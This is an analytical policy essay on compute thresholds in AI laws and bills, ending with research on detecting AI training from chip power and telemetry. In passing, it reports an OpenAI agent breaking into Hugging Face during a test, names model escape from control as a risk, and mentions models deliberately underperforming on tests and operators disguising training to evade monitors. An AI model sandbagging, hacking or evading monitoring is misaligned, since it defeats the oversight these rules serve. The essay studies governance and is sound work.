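The most detailed is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It has the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws and the same three-part definition of a foundation model. The count includes fine-tuning and any later reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries things and is rewarded for success. Money then sorts the developers into tiers, on the basis of the previous 36 months:

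- A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development.
- A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would also need an assessment from an independent organisation licensed by the government. The framework must explain how the developer works out whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Compute thus determines which developers must examine their models for such capabilities. There would be less need for this examination if compute were good evidence that a particular model had a dangerous capability.

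The bill's future is uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline of a revised version, but not the full text, on 19 November. The revision would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

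Anthropic has drafted its own bill, the AEGIS Act, and shown it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as still an early, private draft in November. The bill puts the proposals of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) into legal form. They would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

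Under the draft, the government could ask a judge to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A court would need evidence of that risk, and a large training run would hardly be enough.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, relies on compute most heavily. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory Department of Energy testing programme for developers whose systems cross the compute threshold, which is again 10^26 operations. The bill seems to have no revenue threshold. But the government would test the systems that cross the compute threshold because the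 compute total doesn't show what they can do.

The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. If an H100 chip rented for $2.50 an hour, $100 million would buy 40 million hours, or about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed Meta reached. At half that price, it would buy twice as many FLOP, so the bill's threshold in FLOP would rise as computing got cheaper, without an amendment.

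This bill also shows that a law's coverage can depend on the setting in which a system is used. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing, whereas this breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. The bill might not have applied to the breach, however much the model cost to train.

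### The thresholds side by side

The table gives the position at the beginning of December 2026, except where it names another date.

| Law or proposal | Number | Legal effect | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which brings extra safety duties | General-purpose model; the provider can rebut the presumption |
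| European Commission guidelines (in use) | 10^23 FLOP | Indication that a model is general-purpose | Generates language, or images or video from text; not confined to narrow tasks |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | 10^26 FLOP | Risk management and incident monitoring | A separate list covers sensitive sectors |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | Reports to the federal government | For the lower figure, mainly biological sequence data |
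| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations | Incident reports; a published safety plan from large developers | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties similar to California's | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (awaiting signature in June 2026) | 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties similar to California's | Foundation model; revenue test |
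| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | None | Voluntary early access for the government | Score on a classified cyber test |
| FRONTIER Act (bill under revision) | 10^26 operations | Safety framework, audits and, for the largest, independent assessment | Foundation model; revenue and AI spending |
| Anthropic's framework, basis of the AEGIS Act (private draft) | 10^25 FLOP | Testing, safety plans and outside evaluation | AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion |
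| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | Mandatory government testing | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill in committee) | $100 million of compute | Ability to shut the system down, on government orders if necessary | At least $500 million in revenue from the system |

### Does any of them treat compute as evidence of use?

One part of Executive Order 14110 is the best candidate for a provision that uses a compute threshold to identify a use of AI. It directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the department defined those capabilities, a model would count as having them if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above.

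This rule does mention a malicious purpose alongside a compute threshold, but its wording is about what somebody could do with the model. It would have required a report on a foreign translation company just as much as on a foreign hacking group if both trained models of that size, whatever their intentions. The report might have led officials to look into the customer, and anything they learned about hacking would have come from that inquiry.

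The FRONTIER Act comes close in another way, because it would let an official at the Department of Commerce raise the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. But the bill defines catastrophic risk by what a model might materially contribute to, including weapons, crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and its own escape from control. A developer with entirely benign aims can therefore present such a risk if its model is capable enough. The official is also supposed to consider gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, which affect how much capability a given amount of compute yields but have no obvious bearing on anyone's purposes.

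The remaining criterion, the EU's 10^23 threshold, does concern use in one sense, since an official who learns that a model is general-purpose can expect a great variety of uses. But that variety also makes each use harder to guess, so the finding may well leave the official less certain of the model's use than before. With the Commission's transcription model, by contrast, the official already more or less knows the use.

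## Why regulate by compute if it does not show use, and does the reason still hold?

People who defend compute thresholds mostly agree that compute doesn't show what anyone does with a model. But they argue that a government worried about powerful models has to choose which ones to examine, preferably before release, when there may be no uses to look at yet. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available measure for making this choice. They meant this for general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm, and they wanted other rules for most other problems with AI.

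### A cheap way to choose what to examine

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and ten of them have a dangerous capability. Close examination takes experts and time, so nobody can examine all 1,000. If 50 models exceed a compute threshold, and nine of the ten dangerous ones are among them, experts can find those nine with a twentieth of the effort of examining every model. The threshold also flags 41 harmless models and misses one dangerous one, but it may still be worth having. A filter of this kind has to be easy to apply and miss few dangerous models, but it can be wrong about individual models.

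Compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it before training begins from the model's design and the amount of training data, and has a strong reason to do so anyway because large runs are expensive. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, during training, before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested.

An outsider can also check the compute figure. A cloud provider can confirm from its own records how much computation a customer performed, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. An outsider may need access to the model to confirm a test score.

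Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate. A company could train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the skill the test was supposed to measure. But if the company uses less compute with the same algorithms, it gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator would want.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler assumed an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, at which 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

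Regulators in other fields use similar filters to decide what to examine more closely. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks, it first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and makes a thorough assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society, even though a platform of that size may be harmless.

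Because a compute threshold is a crude filter, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger mostly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. A company could take some precautions at first and drop them if the tests showed that the model was safe. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) similarly present California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. On this view, a compute threshold mainly determines who has to supply the evidence.

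Heim and Koessler would not apply the compute filter to most AI regulation. They want rules on applications to deal with discrimination in areas such as hiring and education, rules for all general-purpose models to deal with copyright and privacy, and criminal and liability law to apply regardless of compute.

### From compute to loss

The filter works only if dangerous models tend to be trained with a lot of compute. Heim and Koessler expect this because more compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

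Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averages the results over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

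A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the resources used in training. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that, when a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text, the loss is approximately

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. The exponent, 0.05, also comes from the results and not from any theory. Since it is so small, loss falls slowly. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%.

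If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP had a loss of 2.00, the formula would predict a loss of 1.78 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.59 at 10^26. The typical probability the model gives the right token would rise from about 1 in 7.4 to 1 in 5.9 and then 1 in 4.9. These gains are modest, but they apply to text on every subject, and predicting the next token sometimes requires knowing some chemistry or following an argument.

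The formula describes past experiments, so it may not hold for larger models or other training methods. It can't hold at every scale, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero. Later versions add a constant for the loss that training can't remove. Better algorithms also change the fitted constants, so the same amount of compute achieves a lower loss than it did a few years earlier.

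### From loss to capability and risk

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a model can improve on average while getting worse at a particular task. Researchers have found tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of those tasks performance improved again as models grew further.

Capabilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 80% of the time. It will get the whole calculation right about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it will get the whole calculation right about 60% of the time. A tester who only checks final answers will see a jump. So if a regulator sets a compute threshold just above the models that failed a test, the next model might pass the test with only a little more compute.

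How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on conditions outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI and how able they are to do it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks. For example, a model that writes perfect fraudulent e-mails is less dangerous if banks stop relying on passwords. More capable models may also be safer in some respects, since they make fewer mistakes and are harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say there isn't enough data to tell whether this added safety outweighs the greater harm that a widely used model can do when it fails.

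The correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker than the correlation at any one step between them. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation at each of the three steps is 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and that each quantity depends linearly on only the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for about a quarter of the variation in risk. That may be enough to decide which models to examine first, but not which ones to ban.

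How people use a model comes in only at the last step, as one of the outside facts that determine how dangerous a capability is. The scaling law contains no information about use. Even if all the correlations were perfect, the regulator would learn how dangerous a model was but not whether a particular customer was a fraudster.

### "Capabilities and use"

Sastry and colleagues make the broader claim that governing compute gives visibility into "AI capabilities and use". Scaling laws support the part about capabilities. They make training compute better evidence of a model's capability than of what kind of model it is. But they don't connect compute to an application or a purpose, because the same reduction in loss benefits the school, the bank and the fraudster.

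Heim and Koessler suggest that training compute may indicate how widely people will use a model, because more capable models tend to attract more users, who rely on them more heavily. Sastry and colleagues' claim is therefore reasonable if "use" means the amount of use. The connection is still loose, because small models are cheaper to run and companies often prefer them for simple jobs. A regulator could better measure how many people use a model by counting them. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users for this reason, although nobody can count a model's users before its release.

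### Hooker's critique and what came after it

In 2024 Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, published a critique of compute thresholds. According to Heim and Koessler, she questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that the thresholds might quickly become obsolete. They replied that she had paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose and had described existing laws inaccurately. The EU's threshold, for example, creates a presumption that a company can rebut, and officials can change the number.

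The two sides were closer in their views of compute as a proxy than this suggests. Heim and Koessler accepted that it was a "very crude proxy for risk", citing Hooker. They also accepted that the main training run might one day matter less to a model's capabilities, but they expected any such change to be gradual, giving regulators time to adjust.

The change began sooner than that reply implied. According to Epoch AI, the main run accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. Later in 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 American mathematics competition before its reinforcement learning and 71% afterwards, although this extra training used only about a fifth as much compute as the main run. If DeepSeek had used the same compute to extend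 the main run instead, the scaling law implies that the loss would have fallen by less than 1%.

Compute for reasoning training was also growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while compute for main runs grew four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast for long, because it would soon take up most of the budget. But its growth undermines Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main run, since a regulator who followed that advice now could leave out a large part of the compute that makes a model capable.

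The EU also counts the later training, which is an improvement, but its total combines operations that add very different amounts of capability. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reasoning training is above the EU's threshold. A model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training and no reasoning training has the same total but would probably do much worse on hard problems.

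Companies also use compute in ways that most counts leave out. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text written by a stronger model, and generating that text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's main training run. The EU counts compute used to generate training data, but Executive Order 14110 did not. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI writes that existing rules don't count the compute for reward models, even though the quality of the grading largely determines what the other model learns.

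Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower, as a safety margin for improvements made after the main training run. They cited estimates that such improvements can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. The margin would cover an improvement at the bottom of that range but not one at the top.

### Why compute may still rank models correctly

These objections weaken the case for a fixed threshold more than they weaken the idea that the models with the most compute are generally the most capable, because the leading companies can use the new methods too. A company with a hundred times as much compute as its rival can use it for reasoning training and reward models as well as for the main training run.

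*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives some further support to this idea. It discusses the finding that many improvements in algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. The paper is about whether AI could rapidly speed up AI research, but if the best new algorithms help large runs most, they also widen the lead of the companies with the most compute.

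A fixed threshold would still become outdated, since the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Heim and Koessler mention a moving threshold, set for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would continue to cover the leading models without new legislation. But the threshold would rise as the largest run grew, exempting older models from scrutiny even if they were as dangerous as before. A moving threshold is therefore the wrong choice if society hasn't adapted to a capability by the time it becomes common.

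### How much compute do the leading models use?

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He gave no figures for individual models.

Anthropic had made a similar statement in March 2025. It told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction that Willison (2025) reproduces. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $20 million to $40 million would buy about 3 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the stated cost is consistent with a model below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic added that its future models would be much bigger. That is consistent with McCandlish's statement, since most models can be below the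 threshold while the largest are above it.

SB 53 may cover too little if one of the leading companies can keep most of its models below the compute threshold without even trying to avoid regulation. California's lawyers and legislators had been more worried that the law would cover too much. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing could bring more and more models over the threshold, including those of developers the law was not meant for.

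SB 53 could still cover Anthropic despite the statement. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the definition of a frontier developer, which includes anyone who has trained or started to train even one model above the threshold. Anthropic's smaller models matter for duties that apply to each frontier model separately.

It is also unclear what the statement implies about the proxy. Companies release small, cheap models as well as large ones, so the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP might simply be the weaker ones. If they included the strongest Claude models, that would be much better evidence that dangerous capabilities can appear below the threshold. The method of counting also matters, because the total for a distilled model may leave out the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. To judge this, outsiders would need a compute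 figure for each model and a description of what the figure includes.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Its own legislative framework has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish's claim supports his company's proposal by making 10^26 look too high. The claim may well be true, but if Anthropic wants to settle a policy question with its own figures, it could publish them.

### Sacks's objection to a lower number

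EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. Leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also apply to much weaker ones. Sacks expects compliance costs to fall hardest on smaller developers, which would help established companies compete against them.

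His figure for the leading models is plausible. It is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known training run, a small difference for estimates of this kind. Heim and Koessler's 2024 categories also partly support him. They described a threshold one step below the leading models as "very cautious", with a large margin of safety but also the greatest risk of burdening companies whose models turn out to be harmless. In 2024, the leading models were at about 10^25 FLOP. If they now take 10^27, an unchanged threshold of 10^25 has become very cautious.

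The argument about small companies is weaker against Anthropic's proposal than against a compute threshold alone. The computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, and would cost perhaps $3 million now if prices have kept halving about every two years. Many small companies can afford that. But Anthropic's framework also sets a threshold for revenue or research spending, and a start-up that spends $3 million on a training run would be well below it.

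Sacks's figure and McCandlish's are hard to reconcile without more information. If the leading models take 10^27 FLOP and most Claude models take less than 10^26, those Claude models may be weaker, in which case compute still ranks the models correctly and Sacks has a point. Or they may be nearly as capable with less than a tenth of the compute, which would be a good reason for a lower threshold. One figure may also include kinds of training that the other leaves out, in which case the two are not comparable.

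### The break-in that California's law did not cover

SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed this narrower law instead. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, now thinks that was a mistake.

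The law's definition of harm seems a more likely reason for the gap than its compute threshold. The threshold is probably not the reason, because one of Epoch AI's two estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is above 10^26 FLOP, and if it is right, OpenAI was already a frontier developer. As the National Law Review summarises it, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The published accounts of the break-in describe nothing on that scale. If OpenAI was already covered, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have made no difference, because the harm would still have been too small.

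A rule about applications might have missed the break-in as well. OpenAI was running the model in its own tests and had not released it, so there was no outside user whose purpose an inspector could have discovered. A list of sensitive sectors such as credit and hiring doesn't include a company's tests of its own products. The danger came from what the model could do and from how OpenAI contained it.

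General law may fill the gap. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. That fits Heim and Koessler's view that liability shouldn't depend on compute. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, too late for the precautions that a threshold is supposed to prompt.

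California also began to reconsider its law. "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which a state agency prepared with outside experts, came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It recommends that the state set safety standards and license independent organisations to check compliance. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, and the company could challenge the order in court. According to CalMatters, developers would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the reporting rules would cover more kinds of incident.

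None of this is binding unless the legislature acts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes standards for major developers. The legislature would have to decide between these, and so would again have to choose a threshold. But the broader reporting rules address what happened at Hugging Face more directly than a new compute figure would, because they concern incidents, not model size.

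### Lower numbers, larger companies or dangerous capabilities?

Lowering the threshold is the simplest way to catch capable models that use less compute, but it means examining more harmless models. In the example of the 1,000 models, a lower threshold might pick out 200 and catch all ten dangerous ones, so finding the last one would take another 150 examinations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the tenth model could do and how much each examination costs, and neither is easy to estimate.

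Who can change the threshold also matters. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed foundation models below the compute threshold from SB 53. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, and instead had the Department of Technology send yearly recommendations to the legislature, so the law now depends on the legislature to update its coverage. The legislature acknowledges in the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leaders, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

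Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms don't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. If a dangerous capability takes less compute each year, the threshold should fall to keep covering models that have it. But better algorithms also let many more people train such models, so a falling threshold would cover start-ups and academics who can't easily bear the cost. They cite Pistillo and colleagues for this concern. A better understanding of the risks could also justify raising the threshold, if models just above it turned out to be harmless.

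Regulating developers by size avoids some of these difficulties. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI doesn't become smaller by training one of its models to imitate another, so it can't escape the rule because some compute was left out of the count. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations partly for this reason. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, takes this idea furthest. It lists a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million in yearly AI revenue or research spending, and 500 employees working on AI, alongside training above 10^26 FLOP. It also adds a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems.

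But rich companies aren't the only ones that can build dangerous models. A size test exempts small developers, which answers Sacks's objection but also leaves out the small developers that SB 53's findings mention. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper to build, the law will miss more of the developers who have them.

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger itself than compute does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for such tests that were before Congress by early December: the MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would have a new regulator in the Department of Commerce set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

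These tests also have problems. A tester can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way, since small changes in wording can change the result a great deal. A developer might choose easy tests, and a model might deliberately do badly. A regulator also still has to decide which models are advanced enough to test, and compute remains useful for that decision.

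Effective compute is one of several measures that fall between compute and capability. It adjusts a compute total for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same test score as an old one with a quarter of the operations, 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because the result depends on which test score is used and researchers don't agree on which to use.

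According to TheZvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another measure of progress, publishing the perplexity of its base models (models that have been through only the main training run) over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the losses of 2.00 and 1.78 in the earlier example correspond to perplexities of about 7.4 and 5.9. A regulator that measured perplexity directly would no longer have to assume that compute predicts loss. But comparisons between companies would need the same test text and a common way to divide it into tokens. A base model's perplexity also doesn't reflect the effects of later reasoning training, where much of the trouble with compute totals began.

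These remedies, like the existing laws, would not show the regulator what customers do with a model. A test of hacking skill comes closest, but it only narrows the subject to computer security.

One of California's recommendations does link compute to a use. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they devote to automating AI development, that is, to having AI systems build new ones. Suppose a company performs 10^26 operations in a month and reports that 10^25 of them went into automated research. The regulator learns about this use only because the company divided the total and labelled the parts. A meter on the data centre could confirm the total but not the amount that went into automated research, because its reading would be the same if the true amount were 5 × 10^25.

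## Can monitoring of running chips show what they are used for?

Repeated readings from a running chip can show whether it is training a model, and sometimes which known program it is running. So far they have revealed much less about what customers use a general-purpose model for. They improve on a compute total by also recording how the chip's activity rises and falls.

Suppose two chips each use 455 watt-hours of electricity in an hour. The first draws 500 watts for 0.7 seconds, then 350 watts for 0.3 seconds, repeating this cycle all hour. The second chip's power draw varies as requests come in. A meter read once an hour gives the same figure for both, but a meter that takes ten readings a second shows that only the first chip has a regular cycle.

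According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a load of that size, but couldn't tell from the size alone that the site was an AI facility.

### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the parameters, while inference has no backward pass or update. During the two passes, the chip's arithmetic units are busy most of the time. The update needs little arithmetic, but the chip has to fetch every parameter from memory, change it slightly and write it back. The arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting, so the power draw falls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this dip was the most distinctive feature of training.

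Training on many chips adds another dip in power. Each chip works out corrections from its own share of the data, and then the chips exchange results, which takes less power than arithmetic. They all do this at the same moment, so the dips add up. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the whole cycle takes about a second, and a large training run's power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured a variation of only about 0.4% on a single chip, which has nothing to exchange.

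Inference is usually less regular, because requests arrive at different times and differ in length.

### Telling training from inference

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and made 930 recordings of five seconds each. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and leaving the chip idle. Of the recordings, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work.

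They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories. It first determined whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether that work was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on language models it had not been trained on. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time, so the recordings contain information about the workload class. The probe took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

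The test was easier than real monitoring in some ways. Every training recording included at least one complete update, and no recording mixed two kinds of work. All the inference was prompt processing, in which a model reads a request. A chatbot also generates its reply one token at a time, which uses the chip differently.

Later results suggest that the classifier may not work well on other recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published versions on recordings of a different model running on the same type of chip. One version misclassified 2.4% of the prompt processing as training. The other, which was trained on a larger set of recordings, misclassified all of it as training.

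Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used telemetry, the routine readings from a chip's own sensors, to detect AI training. They collected nine readings every second from nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to large data-centre chips. The readings included power draw, temperature, memory in use and how busy the chip was. Their classifier caught 98.9% of AI training and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of other work. When tested on a type of chip left out of its own training, the classifier was still at least 99.4% accurate.

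The first two rates are for 30-second stretches, not whole runs. Rahman and Tajdari present them as a baseline for ordinary work, but they calculated the rates from 1,396 runs and made only 983 ordinary ones, so the rates seem to include some disguised training too. Detection is generally less reliable when an operator disguises the work.

Inspectors might prefer a meter outside the building, which they could read without trusting the operator's chips or software. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one that measured the power use of a whole data centre. When it took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large training run. These results are more tentative because the researchers had no recordings from a real data centre. They based their model of training power on published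 measurements, but designed their model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

The detector looks for a steady cycle, which other work can also have. A company that runs a model through a long list of test questions performs inference in regular batches, which could trigger the detector. A non-AI program that repeats the same calculation about once a second could also trigger it.

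The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a classifier can separate the two only as long as their computations look different, and that they may converge. Reinforcement learning already combines training and inference, because the model generates answers that the developer's software then grades and uses to update the parameters. A chip that only generates answers is running inference, even though its work is part of a training run. To classify that work as training, an inspector would need to know how the answers are used.

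### How many alarms would be correct?

At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, training is about 32 times as likely as other work to set off the alarm (98.9% versus 3.06%). By Bayes' rule, an alarm therefore multiplies the odds of training by about 32, which makes it much stronger evidence than most compute totals. But if training is rare enough, most alarms will still be false.

Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 runs and test each of them once:

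| | If 1% of runs are training | If 10% of runs are training |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 989 |
| False alarms | 303 | 275 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 25% | 78% |

When only 100 of 10,000 runs are training, about one alarm in four is correct, because the other 9,900 runs produce more false alarms than the training runs produce correct ones. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of alarms were correct, but 62% of the runs were training, so a cloud company with few training customers couldn't expect the same result.

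The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. If 1% of runs are training, the classifier misses about one training run for every 9,600 other runs it correctly passes. An inspector could therefore be fairly confident that a run without an alarm was not training, unless someone had disguised it.

Testing a run again may add little, because the errors are probably not independent. An inference program that resembles training in one half-minute is likely to resemble it in the next, so a hundred alarms from that program may be little better evidence than one. If the errors were independent, two alarms in a row would multiply the odds that a run is training by about 1,000, and 91% of such double alarms would be correct even if only 1% of runs were training.

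False alarms would also add up during continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 stretches of 30 seconds, so at the measured rate, a chip never used for training would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A practical monitor would have to combine many readings before raising an alert.

The operator of a classifier can choose its sensitivity. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers. The right setting depends on what happens after an alarm. At 25%, an alarm may justify calling the customer, but it would be a poor reason to switch off their chips.

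### Checking work against a declaration

A classifier has to identify a chip's workload from among all the workloads it could be running. Inspectors have an easier task if the operator must declare the work in advance, because they only need to check whether the readings match the declaration.

Kimpson tested whether a chip's supply current can reveal undeclared training, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Software learned the normal range of readings from recordings of these activities, without any examples of training. It then flagged any five-second stretch that differed too much from the normal readings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the training stretches, and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the text generation stretches and 0.1% of the idle ones.

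Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three stretches out of five were suspicious. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is encouraging, but the chip was idle for most of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The true false-alarm rate during text generation could be as high as about six an hour.

An alarm of this kind indicates that the chip is running something undeclared, which may not be AI training. While the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, but a classifier that Kimpson had trained to detect AI training raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged every stretch of a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded each update, so that the model never learned. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

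The method suits operators whose work seldom changes. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference recordings, the software flagged all of it, so an honest operator would have to declare each new kind of work and let inspectors record it. Recordings from a single day are not enough. In one check with a short reference recording, the software flagged 29% of text generation from other days. Kimpson used one small model, with 168 million parameters, and a company that serves hundreds of models would need a much longer declaration.

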